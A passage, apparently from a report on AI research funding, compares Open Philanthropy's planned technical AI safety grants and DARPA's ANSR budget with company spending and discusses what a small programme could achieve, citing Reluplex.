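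Charitable funding was closer in size to the DARPA programmes. In early 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy planned to award roughly $40 million in one round for technical AI safety research, about twice ANSR's budget for that fiscal year. There is no comparable full-year total for 2026 yet.

At a ratio of 1 to 40, DARPA could not have changed the direction of AI by outspending the companies. It had to pay for something they were neglecting, or produce a result cheap enough for them to copy. The ratio doesn't measure whether it succeeded, because even a much larger sum can pay for software that hardly anyone uses, and a small group of researchers can help to start a field, as happened with Reluplex. The table also doesn't divide neatly into money for making AI safe and money for making it powerful, because DeepMind's $440 million included work on safety.
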